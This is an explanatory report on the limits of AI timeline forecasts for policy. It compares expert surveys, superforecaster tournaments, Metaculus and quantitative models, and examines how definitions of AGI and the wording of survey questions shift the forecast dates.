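# Limits of AI timeline forecasts as a basis for policy

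## Who forecasts AI timelines, and what do they say now?

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. The level is usually high, such as being able to do most or all paid work, or the research needed to build better AI. Many forecasters use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, though definitions vary. Governments care about the date because it affects what they should do first. A ministry that expects such systems in 2028 has different worries about unemployment insurance or the security of AI companies than one that expects them in 2070.

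The forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, people with good records of forecasting other things, the general public, and quantitative models. As of late 2026, their central estimates range from 2027 to after 2100.

### What a forecast consists of

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many dates rather than naming one. She gives some probability to the event happening by 2030, more to it happening by 2040, and leaves some for "much later" or "never". The median is the date by which she thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. Newspapers print the median, which doesn't show how widely the probability is spread.

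At the end of 2026, two forecasters could both give 2040 as their median for AGI but disagree about the chance of it arriving much earlier or later. The first might think that a known series of engineering steps remains and will take about fourteen years, so she draws a bell curve centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of four years. The second might think that one idea is missing and that the chance of someone finding it is the same each year until it is found. A yearly chance of a little under 5% would give his median of 2040. The first would then put the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 at about 1%, and the second at about 22%. By 2055, the first would be practically certain that AGI had arrived, while the second would still leave a chance of nearly one in four that it had not.

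The most likely year is a different measure from the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI, and many readers took the title for a prediction. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later. The median falls after the most likely year because such forecasts have a long tail of late dates.

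A "median expert" figure is usually the median of many individual medians, so it doesn't show how unsure each expert is or how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that in the first three rounds of one large panel, 49% of the total variation came from uncertainty within forecasters and 51% from disagreement between them. For example, the top quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the 2040 sales revenue from drugs newly approved in the United States, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%.

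Researchers judge a forecaster's skill by looking at many of her forecasts together. She is well calibrated if the events to which she gives 80% happen about 80% of the time, those to which she gives 10% happen about 10% of the time, and so on. Calibration alone isn't enough, because someone who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, even though her forecasts don't show which events are more likely. The Brier score also rewards forecasts for being closer to 0% or 100% when they point the right way. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

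These scores require many questions with known outcomes. AGI will provide only one outcome, possibly decades from now. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### Surveys of experts

The best-known survey of people who work on AI is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran with collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 researchers took part in the latest round and that almost all the questions were identical to the earlier ones, so answers can be compared over time. Two of the survey's targets recur throughout the debate: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every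 task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL), when every occupation could be fully automated. The 2023 medians were 2047 for HLMI, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 round, and 2116 for FAOL, 48 years earlier.

These respondents know the technology, and as a group they have less reason to be enthusiastic than the staff of the companies racing to build AGI. But *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that publishing papers on one type of algorithm does little to prepare someone to judge trends across a whole field. The respondents also have little at stake in the answer.

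The 2023 figures, including the 2047 estimate, are also getting old, since they reflect what AI researchers thought in October 2023. Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon", in reply to a forum question from AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the most recent large survey.

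The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is smaller and much more frequent. It began in June 2025 with 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists, and it aims to survey them monthly. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the experts wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers. Because the organisers survey the same people repeatedly, they can also track changes in their views. In the spring of 2026, they repeated a question from the first wave about how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale of technologies where electricity is at level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average expected level among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

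LEAP asks both long-term and short-term questions, such as how well AI will do on a particular test by the end of the year. The organisers can score the short-term forecasts while the AGI question remains open.

### Forecasters and platforms

A second tradition relies on skill at forecasting instead of knowledge of AI. Superforecasters are people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Most earned the label by finishing in the most accurate 2% in one year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

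In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs LEAP, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months they made forecasts alone and then in teams, and wrote out their arguments for one another. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, lists the incentives among the features that set the tournament apart from most published forecasts. The organisers gave prizes for good written reasons. Because waiting until 2060 to award prizes was impractical, they used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. This method rewards forecasters for predicting the answers of another group of skilled forecasters, so it rewards accuracy only to the extent that the other group is accurate.

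The superforecasters' median for "advanced AI", defined as a system able to pass four set tests, was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The AI specialists' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100, but only nine of them answered. As participants discussed the question over the tournament, the spread of medians shrank by 38% among superforecasters but grew by 35% among the specialists. Both groups stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

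Metaculus is an online platform where members of the public post probabilities and revise them whenever they like. The platform combines the answers into a community forecast. Members earn scores and a public record, but they may wait a long time for a score on a question about AGI. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which about 1,800 people have answered, is scheduled to stay open until 2199.

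In 2020, the community median for that question was about fifty years away. By early 2025 it had moved up to April 2030, with a 25% probability before the end of 2026 and 25% after 2038. It has since moved later. 80,000 Hours reports a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033 as of February 2026, and a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved on 15 March 2026 shows a median of September 2032.

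People who choose to answer such questions tend to be unusually interested in AI. The same is true of participants in the open survey that the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes. In 2025, they gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Self-selection probably explains some of the gap between that figure and the researchers' 2047, but the later forecast also followed two more years of AI progress and had a somewhat different target.

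### The public

Surveys of the general public are more useful for judging what voters will be ready for than for forecasting the date. LEAP also puts many of its questions to a public sample, which mostly expects slower change than the experts do. In the 2025 waves, the median expert thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public thought 10%.

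Murphy and colleagues split the public sample by forecasting accuracy in other studies and found that neither half systematically expected more progress than the other. They were testing whether careless answers explained the gap, since members of the public have the least incentive to think hard about such questions.

### Models

The fourth kind of forecast starts from measurements. The AI Futures Project, the small group behind *AI 2027*, maintains the most prominent current example, a structural model, which derives a date from assumed causes such as computing power and better algorithms.

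*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains how the original version of the model worked. Its first milestone was an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The modellers started with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. They decided what time horizon an automated coder would need, estimated how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) that would take, and projected when the leading company would have that much.

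In August 2026 they added a method, which they prefer, based on how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They subtract one from the speed-up and estimate how long the result takes to double. For example, engineers who work 1.5 times as fast have a value of 0.5. After one doubling they work twice as fast, and after two, three times as fast. The forecast date is when continued doublings would bring the speed-up to the level of an automated coder.

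The team revises its forecasts roughly every quarter under its members' own names, so its incentive is mainly reputation. The revisions can be large. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. A bigger jump followed in November, after the evaluation organisation METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

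Both estimates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown and reflect the forecasters' overall judgement after looking at the model and several simpler extrapolations. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts METR's evidence but does not go as far. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Laboratory leaders, and the current estimates side by side

The heads of the AI companies belong to none of these groups, but their dates get the most attention. They see the next generation of systems before anyone else does, but they also need to raise money and so may have reason to exaggerate. Sarma and colleagues noted in early 2026 that some of them expected AGI within one to four years. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement that gave no date but said the leading companies "believe they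 could be close to automating AI research". In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most.

| Forecasters | Date | Target | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | Oct 2023 | HLMI | Median 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
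| AI researchers (ESPAI) | Oct 2023 | FAOL | Median 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Superforecasters (XPT) | Oct 2022 | "Advanced AI" (four tests) | Median 2060 | Hadshar |
| Metaculus community | Mar 2026 | "General AI" (four tests, including robotics) | Median Sept 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| Experts (LEAP) | Apr–May 2026 | AGI (non-physical work) | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
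| Superforecasters (LEAP) | Apr–May 2026 | AGI (non-physical work) | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Public (LEAP) | Apr–May 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | Median 2037 (experts: 2030) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, absent a slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
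| Some laboratory leaders | Early 2026 | AGI (definitions vary) | One to four years away | Sarma and colleagues |

The targets in the third column are not the same event, so the rows are not rival answers to one question.

The dates in the LEAP rows assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Panelists first gave the probability that, before then, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, defined as an AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. They then gave dates supposing that this happens. The expert median of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. Including that chance puts the probability of AGI by 2050 at about 40% (80% of 50%) and moves the date by which it becomes more likely than not to the late 2050s.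 These estimates are rough because they come from multiplying the medians of two separate answers, but the shift is real. The earlier dates matter as much for policy. Experts gave 2039 as the date for a 25% chance, again supposing that AGI comes at all, which means about a one-in-five chance within thirteen years.

A government has to settle on one policy, even though the forecasts in this table are far apart. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a regulator that takes three years to set up will open after the systems it is meant to oversee have arrived. If the researchers' median for full automation is closer to correct, a welfare system rebuilt now for a world without jobs would come ninety years early. The midpoint between 2027 and 2116 falls in the early 2070s, but it averages two different events and matches no central estimate in the table.

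## Are the forecasters predicting the same event?

The forecasters are mostly predicting different events. Some are predicting when AI will be able to do every job, including surgery and house wiring, while others are predicting when a single system will pass four tests. The table shows what would have to happen for each of the main forecasts to come true.

| Target | What has to happen | Physical work | Who or what decides |
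|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (ESPAI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Included | No rule given |
| FAOL (ESPAI) | For any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Included | No rule given |
| AGI (LEAP) | A system on sale beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Excluded | More than half of the panel agrees |
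| Weakly general AI (Metaculus "weak" question) | One system passes a conversation test, a language test, a school maths exam and a video game | Excluded | The four tests |
| General AI (Metaculus "strong" question) | One system passes a harder conversation test, answers questions in many fields, passes programming interviews and assembles a model kit | Included | A demonstration, a credible statement by the developer, or a vote of three people |
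| Transformative AI | AI changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Not specified | Often a tenfold acceleration of economic growth |
| "AGI 2027" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The first two rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI could therefore arrive while everyone still has a job. FAOL could arrive before anyone has built the machines, as long as it is possible to build them.

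For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute also requires the system to be commercially available, so a model that a company keeps for its own use wouldn't count. It compares the system with professionals' performance in 2025, so lawyers who later get better at their jobs with AI's help don't raise the standard.

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a much lower threshold. The system must pass a Turing test (judges talk to it and try to tell it from a person), interpret ambiguous sentences with 90% accuracy, match a 75th-percentile student on the maths section of the SAT, and explore all 24 rooms of an old Atari game after less than 100 hours of play. One version of the rules allows fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than that, so it could fail no matter how good it is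 at maths.

On one day in October 2025, the Metaculus forecast was August 2027 for the weak question and October 2033 for the strong one. Because the platform and date were the same, most of the six-year gap probably comes from differences in the questions' criteria. By December 2026, the forecast for the strong question had moved earlier, to April 2030.

80,000 Hours thinks that even the strong definition is too strict in some ways and too loose in others. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind, so AI could be doing most remote work before any system qualifies. It leaves out long projects and original science, so a system could qualify without being able to do most remote jobs.

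Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often turn this definition into a figure for economic growth or for the share of mental work that AI has taken over.

The forecast in the last row is just "AGI 2027." State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists it among nine predictions from an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The other eight describe events, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), contrasts "AGI 2027" with a prediction from the year before, that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from AI shopping agents. Agents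 did start buying things, but nobody could show that they had reached that level, so the review marked the prediction a miss. "AGI 2027" comes with no criterion for grading it. Lee allows that leaving AGI undefined may be honest when nobody agrees on a definition. That seems too generous, since Benaich could claim to have been right after any outcome short of catastrophe.

How much these differences matter depends on how quickly AI gets from one threshold to the next. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave even odds that within 25 years AI would be able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and that within 50 years it would be able to do 99%. Alexander, in the June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, reports that forecasters on Metaculus expected only one to five years between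 systems that meet the weak and strong criteria and AI that beats humans at everything. If the Metaculus forecasters are right, the choice of threshold hardly matters to a government, but if the survey respondents are right, choosing 99% instead of 90% moves the forecast date by about 25 years.

Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The XPT used the same four tests as the strong Metaculus question, and its superforecasters gave a median of 2060 in 2022. Alexander puts Metaculus's 2022 estimates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He combines the weak and strong questions, but that can't explain a gap of roughly thirty years.

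### From a working system to a changed economy

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one. In the first, a system with the relevant ability exists, probably inside the company that made it. In the second, people build it into products and everyday work. In the third, it measurably affects productivity, employment or the balance of power between countries. HLMI and FAOL belong to the first stage and transformative AI to the third. LEAP's AGI falls between the first and second because the system has to be for sale.

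AI researchers usually forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right. Suppose a company finishes an AGI system in 2030. It might spend a year on security tests and another selling only to customers it trusts. Hospitals and banks would then have to work out who is liable for the system's mistakes, and reorganise their work around it. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear. That comparison may well overstate the delay for AI, because software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

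The two predictions are harder to reconcile when the researcher has a more ambitious system in mind. LEAP's AGI may cost five times as much as the worker it outperforms. Few employers would pay that to replace their staff, so it could exist for years without many people losing their jobs. HLMI is by definition cheaper than human workers at everything, so employers would need a reason, such as a legal ban, to ignore it for fifteen years.

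Economists expect fairly modest effects on work even when they assume rapid AI progress. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives figures from a March 2026 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues on what appears to be the US labour-force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6% in 2025. The median forecast for 2050 was 59.2% under slow AI progress and 55.0% under rapid progress. That difference of about four percentage points over 25 years is probably smaller than someone who had read only forecasts of AGI around 2030 would expect.

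### Every task, or every occupation?

The largest gap between two definitions occurs within a single survey, ESPAI. Grace and colleagues report that in all three rounds, AI researchers gave much later dates for machines that can do every occupation than for machines that can do every task.

| Round | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap (years) | HLMI, 10% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | Gap (years) |
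|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2025 | 2036 | 11 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 2027 | 2037 | 10 |

This is odd, because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks in any job, including a surgeon's or a truck driver's. HLMI therefore seems to imply FAOL. FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, and its date should be the same or earlier.

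Grace and colleagues suggest several reasons the respondents may have had different events in mind. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those who answered about FAOL may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. Respondents may also have pictured robots when they read "occupations" and desk work when they read "tasks". Or they may have overlooked the instruction about feasibility and forecast when employers would actually replace everyone. 80,000 Hours adds that respondents may have imagined a few jobs, such as the priesthood, staying human by choice.

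The survey offers some evidence on whether slow progress in robotics explains the gap. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. If slow progress in robotics explained the gap, we would expect trades such as building and plumbing near the top, but no such category made the first five. Jobs such as the priesthood, where being human is an advantage, don't explain much of the gap either, because the definition excluded such advantages.

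Alexander thinks that most respondents had no settled opinion. He compares the result to a 2010 poll in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals" to do so. Many of the researchers had spent their careers on computer vision or robot arms and may never have thought about the end of all human work. The FAOL question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and going through jobs one at a time could easily make full automation seem further away. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first round, already called FAOL a "logically similar question" to HLMI.

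Inconsistency explains the gap better than the idea that respondents were predicting different events. Different groups answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but groups drawn from the same population shouldn't differ by 69 years on nearly the same event. Most explanations based on different events also require respondents to have missed part of what they had just read. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

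The wording of the questions doesn't support using 2047 as the date for the technology and 2116 as the date for jobs. It is also unclear which answer deserves more trust. Going through particular jobs may have made people think harder, or it may just have made them more sceptical.

### How definitions move

The meaning of a term can also change while forecasts keep using it. The rules of the weak Metaculus question defined "an artificial general intelligence" as a system that could pass its four tests. The question's title now refers only to "weakly general" AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes a similar episode from 2023, when a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed about what the model could do but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence.

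People choose a test for AGI because they believe that nothing could pass it without some wider ability. When a system passes without that ability, it makes sense to look for a better test. But a chart of "years until AGI" may then track different events at different times, which is a problem for forecasters.

Forecasters can also lower the bar for the event they are predicting. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a model that gave 2052 for transformative AI, and two years later she moved her own median to 2040. Alexander lists four reasons for the change, including that she had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative. A reader who saw only the two dates might attribute all twelve years to faster progress.

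Writers also sometimes change a definition when they report someone else's numbers. In the summary of their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues correctly describe HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task. But in the methods chapter, where they discuss the 69-year gap, they define it as doing "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, carried out in 2012 and 2013 and published in 2016, and it describes a much easier milestone than the one Grace and colleagues asked about.

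The mistake matters because it makes a puzzling gap of decades look unsurprising. Doing most professions as well as a typical person is far easier than doing all of them better and more cheaply. The summary of the review also describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the survey instructions were to think about feasibility. The RAND team used language models to write most of the text, and each coauthor then checked every reference. Such a check can confirm that a study exists but miss a definition that belongs to a different study.

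Mixing up the two versions of HLMI also hides changes in opinion. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave even odds of HLMI by some time between 2040 and 2050, and researchers surveyed in 2023 gave them by 2047. The later group was answering a much more demanding question, so the similar dates don't mean that experts hadn't changed their minds in a decade. The respondents differed too. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 people in the older survey came from a conference on AGI and might be expected to favour early dates. That paper kept the older wording for its own survey, so two surveys published in 2017 used the name HLMI for different things.

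Smaller errors are common. 80,000 Hours describes HLMI as AI that does every task "better or more cheaply" than humans, but the survey's wording was "better and more cheaply". Taken literally, the changed definition would include a machine that does every task more cheaply but worse than humans. Even the Forecasting Research Institute, in a footnote to its own results, describes LEAP's AGI as outperforming "the top human performance", although the criteria in the same post require only the 90th percentile.

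### A definition made of test scores

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the definition from drifting by drawing on intelligence testing. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measure this with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests and divides human intelligence into broad abilities. They chose ten, including general knowledge, reasoning, working memory and vision, and weighted them equally. A score of 100% means AGI.

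GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

Critics of any single AGI threshold start from this unevenness. Human abilities tend to go together, so "as clever as a typical adult" is a reasonably clear description of a person. An AI can be far above that level in one area and hopeless in another, and then the total depends on how one adds up the parts. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and compares models using a family of averages. With each domain scored from 0 to 1, the formula is

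AGI(p) = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Smaller values of p penalise weak domains more heavily. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is zero if any domain scores zero. The same ten GPT-5 scores give 57% when p is 1, 49% when p is ½ and 0% with the geometric mean.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by setting the threshold at 100%, which any of these averages reaches only when all ten domains do. The choice of average therefore changes how far away AGI seems, but not what counts as reaching it. They also argue that the unevenness seems more mysterious than it is because AI systems use their strengths to compensate for their weaknesses. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories can reread a very long record of the conversation each time. Testing the abilities separately makes the gaps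 easy to see. They accept that a total can mislead, since a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

That produces a definite but very demanding threshold, and much of what governments worry about could happen before any system meets it. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that can create a pandemic pathogen and AI that can attack power grids among the kinds that may arrive before or after AGI. They also say that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

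*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead proposes a profile that compares a system with a sample of people on ten mental faculties. One of its hypothetical systems beats the median person on all ten, and another reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. A newspaper could call either one "human-level AI", but they might arrive years apart.

### What this means for a law about AGI

A law that takes effect "when AGI exists" would leave a court to choose among these definitions. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against six kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under a performance-based definition but not under three others. An economic definition gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the last position rejected the yes-or-no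 question. He did the scoring himself, so someone else might score one or two of them differently. Even so, two competent courts could easily reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

Legislators who insist on the term "AGI" therefore need to write its criteria into the law, and to say who decides whether a system meets them and who may revise them. The strong Metaculus question can resolve on a credible statement from the developer. That may be good enough for a forecasting website, but a company has a reason to keep quiet if AGI would bring it new duties, and to speak up early if its contract pays out on AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. An accountant could check that, but it measures commercial success, and unintelligent products such as the iPhone have also earned billions.

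In most cases it would be better for a law to leave out the word "AGI" and name the ability or effect it is about. A scheme to support displaced workers can respond to measured changes in employment. A law against AI-designed pathogens has to apply as soon as a model can help to make one, whatever its other abilities. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already tie stricter precautions to particular dangerous abilities. LEAP's definition of AGI would be an especially poor trigger for security rules, because a developer could avoid them by not selling its most powerful system.

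## How much does the answer depend on how people are asked?

The way a question is asked can double the forecast. In the 2023 ESPAI, two groups of AI researchers read the same definition of HLMI. The answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years in the group that had to fill in years, and within 34 years in the group that had to fill in probabilities.

### A year or a probability?

In ESPAI's fixed-probabilities format, a respondent sees three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and says how many years it will take for the event to become that likely. In the fixed-years format, she sees three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gives a probability for each. For HLMI the last date is 40 years ahead, because an earlier round used 40 by mistake and Grace and colleagues kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.

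Someone who thinks HLMI is 50% likely within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50% (the fixed-probabilities format), and "50%" when asked how likely it is within 20 years (the fixed-years format). *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports raw answers that differ between the formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. In the fixed-years format, the median probability for 20 years was only 30%, and it reached 50% at 40 years. The organisers assigned the formats at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents can't easily explain a gap that large.

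The same thing happened with narrower questions. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace shop assistants by 2043. In the other format, about 85% of respondents gave that year or an earlier one. AI Impacts (2017) reported the same pattern from 2016 among both AI experts and workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, also used both formats.

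Nobody has established why this happens. Perhaps a list of dates stretching 40 or 50 years ahead makes a distant date seem reasonable, while people given an empty box for "years" tend to enter small round numbers.

It is also unclear which format is more accurate. AI Impacts says it doesn't know, and there is no outcome to check because HLMI hasn't arrived. The survey also covered 39 narrower tasks in both formats, and researchers can score those forecasts as the dates pass. That may not settle the question, because the fixed-probabilities format gives earlier dates and so will look more accurate in any period when AI moves faster than researchers expected.

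Grace and colleagues count the gap as evidence against the accuracy of their respondents' forecasts. Comparisons between survey rounds are more reliable. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years, so the researchers' timelines did shorten.

The survey also includes a less direct estimate. Respondents said how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. If an area has covered a third of the distance in ten years, it needs another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the combined HLMI answer of 24 years and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because each answer covers one area and HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level.

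### When a share of votes becomes a probability

LEAP's organisers ran into a subtler problem in their first wave, in summer 2025. They described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it can write prize-worthy novels and finish years of research in days or weeks. Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%.

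When Murphy and colleagues first published the results in November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of the rapid scenario. But the 23% was a predicted share of votes, not a probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) illustrates the difference with an election. If a forecaster expects Joe Biden to win 55% of the vote, Biden's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, not 55%.

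Two imaginary panelists show how far apart the numbers can be. Ana thinks rapid progress is very unlikely but expects the panel to disagree whatever happens. Ben thinks rapid progress is much more likely and expects the whole panel to recognise it if it happens.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 5% | 23% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it is | 80% | 100% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | 20% | 0% |
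| Average share expected | 23% | 23% |

Ana's figure is 23%, which is 5% of 80% plus 95% of 20%. Ben also answers "23%", although he gives rapid progress more than four times the probability that Ana does.

Ben expects either everyone or no one on the panel to choose "rapid". He still answers 23% because LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so his best answer is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely he thinks each is. If LEAP scored answers by absolute error instead, his best answer would be 0%.

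Probably few panelists did this arithmetic. titotal (2025) points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* that the question ran to three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what to predict. One superforecaster admitted misreading it. The report's footnote described the requested prediction in a third way, as the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

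The institute had good reason to ask about votes, which can be counted even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. The organisers can therefore score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that the question separates a panelist's own opinion from the group's. A stubborn panelist who would call any outcome "rapid" can still usefully forecast how his colleagues will vote. Karger added that the error changed little overall because the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence.

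These are reasons to ask the question, but they don't make the answers probabilities. By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question the organisers asked, but if panelists thought they were answering a different one, what they meant is still unknown.

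titotal suggests asking people for their own probability as well, next to the questions that the organisers can score. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did ask for it, using similar scenarios. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030. LEAP's experts had expected about 72% of their panel to choose one of those two. The respondents weren't the same people, so the wording may not be what caused the difference.

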